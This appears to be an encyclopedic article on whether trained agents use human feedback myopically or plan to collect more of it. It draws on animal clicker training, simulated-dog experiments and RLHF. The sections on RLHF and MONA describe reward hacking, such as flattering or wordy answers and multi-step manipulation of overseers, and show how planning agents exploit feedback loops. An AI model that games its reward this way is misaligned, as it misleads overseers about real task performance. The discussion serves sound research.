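# Myopic and planning use of human feedback in training agents

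## What is the difference between following feedback and planning to get more of it?

Learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a person teaches a software agent or robot by judging its behaviour. The person may press a key for "good" or "bad", give a rating, or pick the better of two attempts. They don't have to program the task or demonstrate it. People have used this method to teach simulated cars, game-playing programs, small mobile robots and, on a much larger scale, chatbots.

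The designer of an agent must choose whether it uses a trainer's feedback myopically or plans to get more of it. A myopic agent chooses each action only for the feedback it expects that action to bring. A planning agent treats feedback as reward and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most in total over many steps. The two methods are equivalent over a single step, but over many steps they can make an agent act in opposite ways. Although planning is usually considered the cleverer method, it sometimes leads the agent to do what the trainer never wanted.

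### Three meanings of one key press

A trainer teaches a simulated dog to walk along a path to the door of a house. The dog takes a step towards the door, and the trainer presses "good". The program controlling the dog receives a number, such as +1. The designer decides what that number means.

Human feedback may be a reward, something good in itself that the agent should get as much of as possible, like a biscuit for a dog. Reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with trial, error and reward, starts from this assumption. A designer who feeds a trainer's key presses into a standard reinforcement-learning program makes the same assumption, knowingly or not.

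The press may instead be a label, with which the trainer tells the agent that stepping forward was the right action on that tile. It carries no reward. *Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, develops this idea for trainers who sometimes make mistakes. If the labels are correct with probability C, and an action has received Δ more "right" than "wrong" labels, the probability that the action is optimal is C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ). With C = 0.8, one "right" gives a probability of 0.8, and three give about 0.98. More presses make the agent more confident that the action is right, but they don't increase the action's reward. Labels also spare the designer from having to choose how large a reward each "right" should be. When Griffith and colleagues converted the same labels into rewards for comparison, the best reward size they tried was 100 in a small version of Pac-Man and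 1 in a small version of Frogger.

Or the press may depend on how the step compares with the dog's usual behaviour. A trainer might say "good" when a dog that has spent the morning in the flowerbed reaches the path, but not when a dog that always walks to the door takes the same step. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that people do give feedback of this kind, and built a learning algorithm, COACH, around it.

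These readings differ most clearly when the trainer stops giving feedback. An agent that collects reward now gets zero where it used to get one, so it has a reason to look for reward elsewhere. An agent that counts labels has nothing new to count and keeps its estimate. If feedback is a comparison with the dog's usual behavior, silence means that the dog is behaving as usual, which is fine for a well-trained dog.

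In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of methods that adjust rewards during training, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward as the central theoretical contribution of work on interactive training. This is a claim only about trainers. How far ahead the agent looks is a separate choice, and explaining its consequences requires some notation.

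### The notation, on two tiles

In a smaller version of the dog's world, there are only two tiles in front of the door, a far one and a near one. The tile the dog stands on is the *state*, s, and its next move is the *action*, a. From the far tile it can only step forward; from the near tile it can step forward through the door or back to the far tile. A *policy*, π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, a = π(s), and here the policy is "always step forward". The *reward*, R(s, a), is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for a step away from it, and the session ends when the dog is inside.

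The *return* is the sum of present and future rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of its value, and a reward ten steps away for about a third. How far-sighted a given γ makes the agent depends on the length of a step. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) mentions a project in which γ was 0.99 but each step lasted only five milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only about 13 per cent of its value.

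Three more quantities build on the return. The *state value* V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. The *advantage* A(s, a) is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that state. The table gives all three for the dog that always steps forward.

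| Quantity | Formula | At γ = 0 | At γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the near tile | V(s) = Q(s, π(s)) | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the far tile | V(s) = Q(s, π(s)) | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 |
| Stepping back from the near tile | Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γV(next state) | −0.5 | −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.21 |
| Advantage of stepping back | A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) | −1.5 | +0.21 |

At γ = 0, stepping back is worth −0.5, because only the scolding counts. At γ = 0.9 it is worth 1.21, more than the 1 for going through the door, because after one scolding the dog can walk up to the door again and collect two more presses. Pacing back and forth forever is worth even more, about 2.1 from the near tile. Researchers call such a loop a positive circuit. In this example, the loop is worth more than going through the door once γ passes about 0.82, so a moderately patient agent still walks in, but a very patient one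 keeps pacing.

The advantage also formalizes the reading of feedback as a comparison. Suppose the trainer values a step forward from the near tile at 1 and the other step at −0.5, ignores anything later, and watches a dog that steps forward only half the time. The average value is 0.25, so a step forward has an advantage of 0.75 and deserves a "good". Once the dog always steps forward, the average is 1 and the same step has an advantage of zero. A trainer who judges by advantage will therefore give less and less praise as the dog improves, even though the trainer still wants the same behavior.

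Much of the trouble comes from confusing reward with value. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, explain the difference with a jar of honey. Eating the honey is rewarding, while opening the jar has value only because it leads to the honey, so it would be incoherent to value opening the jar without caring about what follows. They argue that praise works best when the learner treats it as information about value, a sign that the action leads toward something good. An agent that treats praise for opening the jar as reward has a reason to keep closing and reopening it to get more praise.

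### What changes when γ is zero

Setting γ to zero removes every term of the return except the first, so Q(s, a) = R(s, a), and the value of an action is the feedback it brings. The agent then only has to learn what feedback the trainer would give for each action in each state. It can learn this from labelled examples, such as (near tile, step forward, +1) and (near tile, step back, −0.5). This is supervised learning, which has better-developed tools than reinforcement learning. The resulting predictor is a *reward model*, and the agent takes whichever action has the highest predicted feedback. TAMER, the framework that Knox and Stone developed for training agents by key press, works this way.

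When the discount factor γ is zero, it also matters less whether feedback is a reward or a label. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) modelled a learner for each interpretation in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* and showed that their behaviour can diverge only if the reward-collecting learner takes future feedback into account. A designer who is unsure which one trainers intend can limit the effect of a wrong guess by keeping the agent short-sighted.

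An agent that only follows feedback can still complete tasks longer than one step if its trainer looks ahead. Suppose there is a fence between the dog and the door, and the only gap is at one end, so the dog must first take a few steps away from the house. A trainer who can see the whole garden presses "good" for those steps, and the dog gets round the fence without planning. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built TAMER on the observation that an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects and judges it within moments. The agent therefore doesn't have to work out which of its past actions deserves the credit for a much later success.

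Feedback of this sort is closer to an action value (Q) than to a reward (R). *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), a paper on teaching robots to handle objects, states formally that an agent that learns the trainer's feedback and acts greedily on it is in effect learning Q\*, the action values of the best possible policy, directly from the person. If so, an agent that plans over the same feedback counts the future again at every step, because the judgements it adds up already include the future.

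Work on language models has returned to the same division of labour. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) starts from the ordinary objective, in which the agent maximises the reward for its current action plus the expected value of the state that follows. It replaces the second term with *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The objective becomes r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a), immediate reward plus approval, and does not depend on what happens in later steps. The overseer must give approval without seeing how the action turned out, because otherwise the score would depend on real outcomes and the agent would again have an incentive to manipulate them. An agent trained this way can still carry out a long plan, but training gives it no reason to learn one that makes no sense to the overseer, so it will miss some excellent plans.

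### What the agent maximises and what the trainer wants

Knox and Stone distinguish two easily confused standards. The *learning objective* is what the agent maximises, for instance its return at γ = 0.9. The task objective is what the trainer has in mind, which the agent never sees, and *task performance* is how well the agent meets it. The pacing dog does better on its learning objective than an obedient dog would, with a return of 2.1 rather than 1, but it never enters the house. A rising total of feedback is therefore poor evidence that training is going well, and an experimenter has to measure task performance separately.

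In language models, this gap is usually called reward hacking, which means getting high reward for behaviour that the designer did not want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of such training, gives examples that include repetitive, wordy and stylistically overdone answers that score well with the reward model and badly with people. An agent with γ = 0 will still learn to flatter if one flattering answer is enough to earn a high rating, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method. Myopic training removes the incentive for hacks that need several steps to work together.

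Whether planning goes wrong can also depend on whether the task ends, a detail the trainer may never notice. The dog's task above is *episodic*: it ends at a final state, and no reward after that point counts towards the steps that led there. An agent that collects reward therefore gives up all later reward by going through the door. A *continuing* task has no such cut-off. Suppose that going through the door puts the dog back on the far tile and the agent keeps counting reward. Always stepping forward now earns +1 per step forever, a return of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, while turning back once from the near tile is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.5. With the same trainer, presses and γ, the planning dog now goes through the door. Knox and Stone did this in their experiments on continuing tasks, sending the agent from the goal straight back to the start.

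Setting γ to zero avoids these hazards, but a myopic agent learns only which steps the trainer likes, not what the steps are for. If someone blocks the path, its reward model still predicts the most reward for the old route, and the trainer has to teach a new one. A planner can work from a much simpler reward, such as 0 for reaching the door and −1 for every other step. If it also knows how its actions move it, it can find a way round by itself, perhaps a better one than any the trainer knew. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, liken the myopic approach to the way pets and young children choose between options, and acknowledge that it requires the trainer to micromanage.

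When does planning over human feedback lead an agent to exploit its trainer's signals, or to drift away from what the trainer wants, in ways that a myopic agent would avoid? Where myopia does avoid these problems, how much extra work does it require from the trainer, and how much does the agent never learn to do?

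## How do animal trainers use reinforcement?

Animal trainers mostly work as though their animals were myopic. They try to signal the animal at the moment it does something right, assuming the signal will make it more likely to repeat what it was just doing. The method doesn't require the animal to plan. Some animals may plan anyway, and a few training experiments are hard to explain unless the animal looks at least a short way ahead.

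### The click

A trainer can't feed a dolphin at the top of its leap. By the time the fish arrives, the dolphin has landed, turned round and swum to the side of the pool, and the fish may strengthen any of these actions. *Function matters* (Dorey and Cox, 2018) traces the usual remedy to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1951 advised trainers to sound a signal right after the movement and then give the food. A year later, a journalist challenged Skinner to teach a Dalmatian to run up a wall. He used a camera flash as the signal, and the dog was jumping up the wall within 20 minutes.

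Many dog trainers now use a clicker, a small metal noisemaker. Before training, they "charge" it by repeatedly clicking and then feeding the dog, until the dog expects food at the sound. There is no agreed number of repetitions. *What's in a Click?* (Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 34 studies of such signals. Some used up to 60 pairings a day, while almost a third reported no separate pairing stage.

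Trainers attribute three possible functions to the click. It may be a conditioned reinforcer, a sound that has become rewarding in itself through its association with food. It may be a marker that singles out one movement from everything else the animal is doing. Or it may be a bridge that covers the delay before the food arrives.

Dorey and Cox point out that "marker" means something different in the laboratory than it does to trainers. A laboratory marker is unexpected, follows wrong responses as well as right ones, and does not predict food. It still helps animals learn when food is delayed, perhaps because they remember the marked response better. It only draws attention to what the animal just did, without praising it. A trainer's click follows only right responses and does predict food, so experiments with laboratory markers don't show that a click works the same way. Dorey and Cox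 add that no one has demonstrated that the click is a conditioned reinforcer.

### Shaping, luring and thinning

A trainer who wants a dog to put both front paws on a wooden board could wait a long time for the dog to do it unprompted. Trainers usually solve this by *shaping*, or rewarding small steps towards the goal. Cimarelli, Schoesswender and colleagues (2020), in *Partial rewarding during clicker training does not improve naïve dogs’ learning speed*, clicked first for a glance at the board, then for moving a paw towards it, taking a step, sniffing it, putting one paw on it and finally putting both on. Once a dog reached a new step, the experimenter stopped clicking for the old one.

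The same sniff can therefore get a click early in the session and nothing ten minutes later. A learner that treated the first click as a permanent measure of sniffing's value would be badly misled. Shaping works if the animal tries something slightly different when its usual move no longer gets a click, and it requires the trainer to judge each movement against what the animal can already do.

It also gives a planning animal a chance to exploit the training. In *The click is not the trick*, Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues taught shelter puppies to sit still for longer and longer. A puppy first had to sit for one second to earn a piece of hot dog. The required time rose by three seconds after three correct sits in a row and fell by three after two failures in a row. Each puppy had at most 50 attempts. A perfectly obedient puppy would earn 50 pieces for about 20 minutes of sitting. A puppy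 that planned ahead could sit correctly twice, get up too soon the third time, and repeat the pattern. The required time would stay at one second, and the puppy would earn 34 pieces for about half a minute of sitting. It would lose little by failing, because the trainer threw a different treat across the pen after every attempt, including failed ones, to start the next one.

The rule is safe only if the learner doesn't work out how its current behaviour will affect the later standard. Trainers who use shaping rely on this all the time, usually without having to think about it.

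*Luring* is quicker, but it suits only positions and very simple movements. The trainer holds a treat in front of the dog's nose, moves it so that the dog follows it into a sitting position, and then feeds the dog. The dog needs no plan here either, since the food is in view from the start. After some repetitions, the trainer makes the same gesture with an empty hand, and later gives only a word. The trainer has to remove the food because the dog may otherwise learn only to follow it.

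Once a behaviour is reliable, the trainer rewards it less often. Smith and Davis (2008) taught dogs to touch a traffic cone with their noses, then rewarded only every second touch on average. This assumes that the dog will tolerate some unrewarded touches and won't take each one as a sign that it has made a mistake.

Most trainers say that food should follow every click, because otherwise the click would lose its meaning. Others argue that uncertainty about the food keeps the dog keen. Cimarelli and colleagues compared the two policies in 30 pet dogs, feeding half of them after every click and the other half after 60 per cent of clicks. The dogs fed every time needed a median of 39.5 clicks to learn to put their paws on a board, and the others needed 32.5. The difference between the groups was not significant, and individual dogs needed anywhere from 8 to 194 clicks.

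The experimenters then tested the dogs' mood. The dogs had learned that a bowl on one side of the room held food and a bowl on the other side was empty. When the bowl stood in the middle, the dogs from the 60 per cent group were slower to go to it, which Cimarelli and colleagues read as pessimism. This evidence is fragile because the difference between the groups disappeared in a score that adjusted for each dog's running speed. If the difference is real, the dogs cared about what came after the click, because a missing piece of sausage should not matter to a learner that took the click purely as a verdict.

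### What experiments say about timing

Prompt reward generally helps. *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* studied damage to a brain area that matters for reward, with 24 undamaged rats as the comparison group. These rats pressed a lever for a reward that came immediately, after 10 seconds or after 20 seconds. By the tenth session, rats with longer delays were pressing less. *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice* found the same pattern in 16 undamaged rats.

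A later reward sometimes works better, however. In *Effects of Stimulus Timing on the Acquisition of an Olfactory Working Memory*, five mice learning an odour task got water earlier if they licked earlier, while six others got it at a fixed time, about 1.35 seconds later on average. The mice that waited longer learned in fewer trials, 306 against 449. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests that a predictable delay can be less harmful than a variable one. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a 2026 review, describes related experiments in people. In one, people learning a motor skill reached an early plateau with a six-second delay but kept improving with a one-second delay. In others, people judged causes better, despite a delay, when they had cues to how each trial was structured. Delay seems to hinder learning partly because the learner can't tell which action the reward is for.

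In most direct comparisons, dogs trained with a click don't learn faster than dogs trained without one, even though a click should solve this problem. *Can clicker training facilitate conditioning in dogs?* (Chiandetti, Avella and Fongaro, 2016) and *Clicker training does not enhance learning in mixed breed shelter puppies* (Dorey, Blandina and Udell) compared a click followed by food, a spoken word followed by food, and food alone, as did Gilchrist and colleagues. The table shows their results alongside older experiments from Dorey and Cox's review.

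| Learners | Task | Comparison | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 horses | Press a lever | Buzzer and food, or food alone | No difference | Dorey and Cox |
| 60 horses, in six groups | Touch a cone | Click and food, or food alone | No difference | Dorey and Cox |
| 12 shelter dogs | Sit for a stranger | Click and food, or "good dog" and food | Similar on day one; click group slower to sit two days later | Dorey and Cox |
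| 51 dogs | Open a bread box | Click, word or food alone | No difference | Chiandetti and colleagues |
| 30 shelter puppies | Stay | Click, praise or food alone | Food alone beat click | Dorey and colleagues |
| 89 shelter puppies | Sit for longer and longer | Click, word or food alone | Food alone beat word; click in between | Gilchrist and colleagues |
| 75 shelter puppies | Touch a cone at a distance | Click, word or food alone | No difference | Gilchrist and colleagues |
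| 90 shelter puppies | Touch particular blocks | Click, word or food alone | No difference | Gilchrist and colleagues |

A few studies report positive results. Dwarf goats learned to match shapes on a touch screen faster when a tone followed correct answers, but they also heard a different tone after mistakes, so it is unclear which tone helped. Piglets trained with a clicker learned to fetch in fewer trials than piglets trained with a spoken word, but then did worse at choosing the right object. Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, summarises a randomised trial (n = 28) on training detection dogs that found a medium-sized benefit from a marker.

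Pfaller-Sadovsky and colleagues also calculated a medium effect for clicker training, from six studies with 23 animals. But they compared training with a period of no training. The result shows that clicks and food together can teach an animal something, but it doesn't show whether food alone would have worked as well.

Faunalytics' *Clicker Training For Dogs* describes a survey in which owners who use clickers did report faster learning. They may be wrong, or the experiments may have been too easy. In most of them the food arrived almost at once, so the click had little delay to bridge. Of the 34 studies that Pfaller-Sadovsky and colleagues reviewed, 20 did not clearly state how long the animal waited between signal and food. A fair test would delay the food by several seconds, as trainers often must when the animal is far away. *Effect of Attentional Bias on the 3D Rotated Objects Recognition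 Ability* used a clicker for this reason. The dogs had to touch a target some distance from the owner, who gave out the food and could click at once.

Smith and Davis found one clear difference between dogs trained with a clicker and dogs trained with food alone. The clicker-trained dogs learned no faster, but they kept touching the cone for longer after the food stopped. They still heard a click for each touch. The click may have kept some of its value as a reward, or the dogs may have been slow to notice that anything had changed.

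### Animals that look further ahead

Trainers' habits fit a myopic learner, but food is a real reward, so an animal that wants it has reason to learn what leads to it. Ho and colleagues describe several ways it might do this. It might form simple associations, so that value spreads backwards from the food to the action before it, and then to the action before that. It might also build an internal map of which actions lead where and use it to plan. Skinner's rats learned the first step backwards easily. After hearing clicks paired with food, they learned to press a lever that produced only the click.

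The value may not spread back very far. The review *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* describes an experiment in which animals strongly preferred the option with the shorter delay, even when the other would have given them more food overall. This looks like a discount factor γ well above 0 but a good deal lower than a programmer would choose for a planning agent. It would explain why trainers seldom have to worry about puppies planning their behavior to influence their future training.

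The best-known animal said to have exploited its trainers is Kelly, a dolphin at the Institute for Marine Mammal Studies in Mississippi. The institute's dolphins could trade litter from their pools for fish. According to *Why dolphins are deep thinkers*, an item in the boating magazine *Soundings*, Kelly hid paper under a rock and tore off one piece at a time, collecting a fish for each. Mad Scientist Journal's *Strange Science* adds that she saved some of the fish to lure gulls, which earned a larger reward. Both accounts trace back to a 2003 article in *The Guardian*. A friend of the journal contacted the institute's director, who, in the reply the journal reports, said that Kelly was alive and living in the Bahamas but did not mention the paper or the gulls. The story may well be true, but it is not an experimental finding.

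Even if the story is true, tearing the paper takes little foresight. A dolphin that once handed in a torn scrap and got a whole fish could learn to tear paper by ordinary trial and error, because the fish came moments later. Baiting gulls with a fish would be harder to explain that way, because giving up a sure meal now for a bigger one later takes planning.

In either case, the trainers caused the problem by giving fish for pieces of paper when they wanted a clean pool. They could change the criterion, for instance by accepting only whole sheets or by giving fish when the pool has no litter left. They could also withhold fish for scraps until the tearing stopped. Smith and Davis's results with dogs suggest that a trainer who does this should also withhold the click, since an animal that still hears it may take longer to stop.

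Changing the criterion for reward can have a powerful effect on an animal's behavior. In the 1960s, trainers in Hawaii began to reward a dolphin named Hou only for movements they had not rewarded before. After a while Hou became much more active and produced an upside-down tail slap, a sideswipe with its tail and a spin in mid-air. By the time the trainers stopped, after 33 sessions, Hou's movements had become so complex that the trainers had trouble telling them apart. In practice, this kind of correction is limited by the trainer's ability to see what the animal is doing.

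### A virtual dog and a robot dog

By the late 1990s, engineers were borrowing these methods. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning (1997)* describes a mobile robot that started with built-in sequences of actions. The program edited these sequences in response to the trainer's reinforcement, and the robot learned several tasks from the same starting behaviour.

*Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters* (Blumberg, 2002) presented an animated dog that a person could clicker-train. The dog learned to perform actions in response to sounds and could combine its existing movements into new ones. The program drew on reinforcement learning, so it treated the trainer's signal as a reward, which raised the value of the action the dog had just performed in response to a particular cue. Blumberg also used ideas from animal training to shrink the learning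 problem so that the dog could learn while a person played with it.

*Robotic clicker training* (Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2002) describes work with AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot dog. A patent for the method, *Training of autonomous robots*, explains why the researchers chose shaping. They had first tried waiting for the robot to perform the right behaviour by chance and then naming that behaviour, but this took too long with a large repertoire.

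AIBO's behaviours formed a graph in which each link gave the probability of moving from one behaviour to another. When the trainer said "good", the robot tried other behaviours close to the one it had just performed. When the trainer said "Bravo!" or patted it on the head, the robot stored the behaviour and waited to hear a name for it. To teach the robot to dig, the trainer said "good" when it sat down, kept quiet when it pushed with both front legs, said "good" when it raised its left front paw as if to wave, and said "Bravo!" when it dug.

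The robot couldn't determine whether its new word meant digging or the whole sequence of sitting, waving and digging. At the next command, it performed the whole sequence. If the trainer didn't praise it, the robot tried shorter versions until the trainer approved one. In a more elaborate design, "good" also made the robot more likely to repeat the same transition, which is a myopic use of feedback.

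The robot used "Good" to decide where to search and "Bravo!" to decide what to store. It wasn't trying to collect either word, so it had nothing to gain by prolonging the lesson. A real dog often does. Kaplan and Oudeyer describe a version of clicker training in which the dog gets a treat only for the finished behaviour, but most trainers give one after every click. The dog is then fed for each partial step, so one with enough foresight would have a reason to delay finishing.

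## What do people mean when they reward or punish a learner?

Professional animal trainers learn when to click and when to stop clicking, but most people who train software agents have had no such practice. Their feedback depends on what they assume about the learner. In experiments with simulated dogs, people mostly used rewards and punishments to tell the dog which actions were right, and they kept doing so when the dog walked in circles to earn more rewards.

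### Two expectations about the learner

Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), give the example of a two-year-old whose parents give him candy for using the toilet. They may be offering an incentive, expecting him to conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy. Or they may be sending a message, expecting him to conclude that using the toilet must be correct because they gave him candy for it.

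Ho and colleagues built a model learner to match each expectation. The reward maximiser treats the teacher's feedback as reward and looks for the policy with the highest return. The verdict reader tries to work out which policy the teacher has in mind, π\*. It starts with a list of possible policies, and after each piece of feedback it shifts its belief towards the policies that would explain it:

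P(π\* | history) ∝ P(π\*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π\*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π\*) × …

The feedback f is a number from −1 to +1. In the version that people later trained, the probability of feedback f is 1 / (1 + e^(−2f)) if the action matches the target policy and 1 / (1 + e^(2f)) if it doesn't. Suppose a dog has three possible moves from a tile and no idea which is right. A treat (+1) raises the probability that the dog's last move was correct from a third to about 79 per cent, while silence (0) leaves it unchanged.

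The two learners behave alike when γ is zero or when there is only one choice to make, such as whether to press a lever. They behave differently when later feedback counts and the trainer has created a positive circuit. The reward maximiser then has a reason to keep going round it, like the pacing dog. The verdict reader doesn't, because later right steps don't make a wrong step right. So trainers need to avoid positive circuits only if they expect a reward maximiser. They can do this by rewarding the learner just for reaching the goal, or by punishing the way back heavily enough.

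### The garden-path task

Ho and colleagues designed an experiment around this difference in 2015. A simulated dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid of tiles, and the house is at the top right. The dog should reach the house by following a path up the left side and along the top, without stepping on the flowers in the garden that covers the other four tiles. The researchers chose a dog because people know dogs well but are unlikely to credit them with sophisticated thinking.

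After each step, the trainer moved a slider that ran from −1 (a mild but uncomfortable shock) to +1 (a few treats), with a scolding at −0.5, nothing at 0 and praise at +0.5. According to the instructions, equal distances from the middle were equally good or bad for the dog.

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online each saw 24 different dogs take one step apiece, covering every step the grid allows. Because people saw no other steps by the same dog, their answers show how each person would reward or punish each step on its own.

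The researchers were most interested in a loop of six steps: up, up, right, down, down, left. The dog follows the path for three steps, takes two steps down through the garden, and then steps left onto the tile where it began. If a trainer praised each correct step and scolded each wrong one, the loop would earn four praises and two scoldings, for a total of +1. The real trainers' totals for the loop averaged +1.20, and 36 of the 39 were positive.

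When asked, 35 of the 39 trainers said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all, which suggests they didn't expect the scoldings to put the dog off. Ho and colleagues re-analysed the data in 2019, looking at five different loops and counting a loop through the garden only if the trainer's own answers implied that the dog would like it. By this test, too, 36 of the 39 had created at least one positive loop. A simulated reward maximiser with γ = 0.99 found a loop to exploit in the feedback of 38 of them.

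People created these loops by rewarding steps in the middle of the task, not by being generous overall. Their feedback averaged −0.03 across all steps, so they punished about as much as they rewarded.

The trainers did not all follow the same rule. The 2015 analysis found two groups of 17 people each, with five left over. One group rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, much as the verdict model predicts. The other rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. (The 2019 analysis measured similarity between trainers differently and found groups of 15 and 16, with eight left over.) Only one person's feedback looked like incentives for a reward maximiser.

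Trainers who reward places create an even easier loop, since the dog can walk back and forth on the path without being scolded. Most of these trainers had understood the task, since 12 of the 17 mentioned the house when asked beforehand what the dog was supposed to learn. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or assumed that the dog could already tell path from garden. But their feedback would also confuse a learner that takes it as a literal verdict, because steps in both directions would be marked "right". The experiment is therefore better evidence against the incentive view than for the simple verdict view.

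The slider combined treats and shocks, which are standard incentives, with praise and scolding, which are more like speech, so people might have used the two kinds differently. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, giving half of them a scale of physical feedback only (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and the other half a scale of words only, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. Positive loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of the 40 with the verbal one.

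### One dog over several days

A trainer might reward every small success at first and stop once the dog knows the way, as many dog trainers do. The loops would then be temporary. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog over eight "game days" of up to six steps each. The dog followed a script that the trainers didn't know about. It blundered about for two days, improved over the next three, and walked straight to the house on days six and seven. On day eight it walked the six-step loop. All of the trainers thought the dog was at least somewhat responsive.

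The loop still earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 trainers gave it a positive total. Rewards for correct steps had fallen by only about 0.03 a day, according to the 2019 analysis. On the last day, a correct step along the path still earned about +0.65, more than spoken praise. The trainers knew how well the dog was doing, and their daily ratings of its ability closely followed the script's actual error rate, with an average correlation of about 0.95.

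Two perfect days may be too few for a trainer to stop giving rewards. In a longer version of the experiment, Ho and colleagues gave 41 people a dog that behaved perfectly for seven days in a row before it walked the loop on day 12. This time people gave the loop only +0.19 on average, which is not reliably different from zero. They still gave correct steps along the path about +0.43.

This result supports the message view least. Ho and colleagues reply that trainers who were deliberately removing the loop could quickly have made its total negative, and that other loops may have remained positive. Both points are fair, but the trend suggests that patient trainers eventually remove some of the incentive to go round the loop. This comes too late to help much, because an agent that learns from live feedback would encounter the loop during the first few days, when the rewards are largest.

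### Dogs that learn from the feedback

In both experiments the dogs ignored their trainers. If a real reward maximiser began to circle, its trainer might notice and change tactics. Ho and colleagues therefore ran three more experiments, each with 180 people, in which the learner actually learned. Each person trained one of six programs for ten game days of up to ten steps, using five buttons instead of the slider.

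Four of the programs were reward maximisers. Two of these learned by trial and error, and two planned using a map of the grid. Within each pair, one program initially assigned neutral values to untried moves, and the other assigned them high values. The remaining two were verdict readers. One initially treated all 2,592 possible policies as equally likely. The other considered only the 398 policies that would be best if each tile were simply good, bad or neutral.

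Before recruiting anyone, the researchers simulated 1,000 teachers for each combination of program and teaching style to check that all six programs could be taught in ten days. Simulated teachers who rewarded only entry into the house, and punished steps into the garden or back along the path, eventually taught the task to every program, including the verdict readers. Those who rewarded each correct step succeeded mainly with the verdict readers. The first style, which uses feedback as an incentive, would therefore have been safer for a teacher who didn't know what kind of dog they were training.

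Human trainers taught all six programs to stay on the path, but in the first of three experiments only the programs that read feedback as a verdict on their actions learned the whole task. Those that tried to maximise reward walked about on the path, collecting praise, without going in. In the second experiment, the programs no longer made random exploratory moves, so trainers could see more clearly what they had learned. In the third, the learner was a four-year-old boy with muddy shoes who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet, and the feedback was verbal. Learners that read feedback as a verdict were also easier to train in the second and third experiments.

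In all three experiments, people had less success training the programs that planned over a map than those that learned by trial and error. Ho and colleagues explain that the trial-and-error programs sometimes reached the house only because they had failed to find the loop that would have earned more reward.

Trainers hardly adjusted their rewards to the type of learner. In the first experiment, they gave verdict readers and reward maximisers about the same rewards for steps along the path. If anything, they gave slightly more to the programs that planned, which were best able to exploit the rewards. In the second, they gave reward maximisers slightly more for steps close to the house. The third experiment showed no detectable difference.

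### Praise, hints and silence

Other studies have found that human trainers have habits that cause problems for an agent that treats feedback as ordinary reward, the best known being a preference for praise. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot could pick up, put down and use ingredients and utensils in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. Trainers could use the mouse to send it a reward between −1 and +1 at any time.

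On average, 69.8 per cent of the rewards were positive. Most trainers gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of the session, when the robot was still doing badly, so good performance alone may not explain the imbalance. Some trainers said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from encouragement. The robot also didn't visibly react to negative rewards, so people may have decided that these had no effect and stopped giving them.

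Knox and Stone found the same preference in trainers who had only two keys, for +1 and −1. When they taught a simulated robot to navigate a maze of 30 tiles, 86.6 per cent of them created positive circuits. This is close to the figure for the garden path, even though the maze was larger and the agent was learning as it went, so positive circuits are unlikely to be specific to one small grid.

The learner's appearance may matter as well. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm trying to move a soft toy. A screen on the robot displayed either a cute face with large, low-set eyes or a face with small, high-set eyes. Each person judged four recordings of each version, two successes and two clear failures, by pressing "p" or "n" as the robot moved. They gave 2.65 positive presses for every negative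 one when the robot had the cute face, and 1.71 when it had the other.

The difference between the faces could easily be due to chance (p = 0.061 on a one-tailed test, in a very small group). More strikingly, people praised even the plainer robot more than they criticised it, although half of its attempts had failed. Some of this praise may have been deserved, since a failed attempt can include several good movements. But several participants encouraged the robots or said they were doing their best, and this kind of praise is weak evidence that a movement was correct.

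People also use rewards to give hints. In the cake experiment, a trainer could click on an object to show what a reward was about. Thomaz and colleagues told all the trainers that these object rewards were feedback, but 15 of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf in front of the robot. The robot hadn't done anything with it yet, so the reward can only have meant "pick this up next". For eight trainers, fewer than half of their object rewards were about the object the robot had just used.

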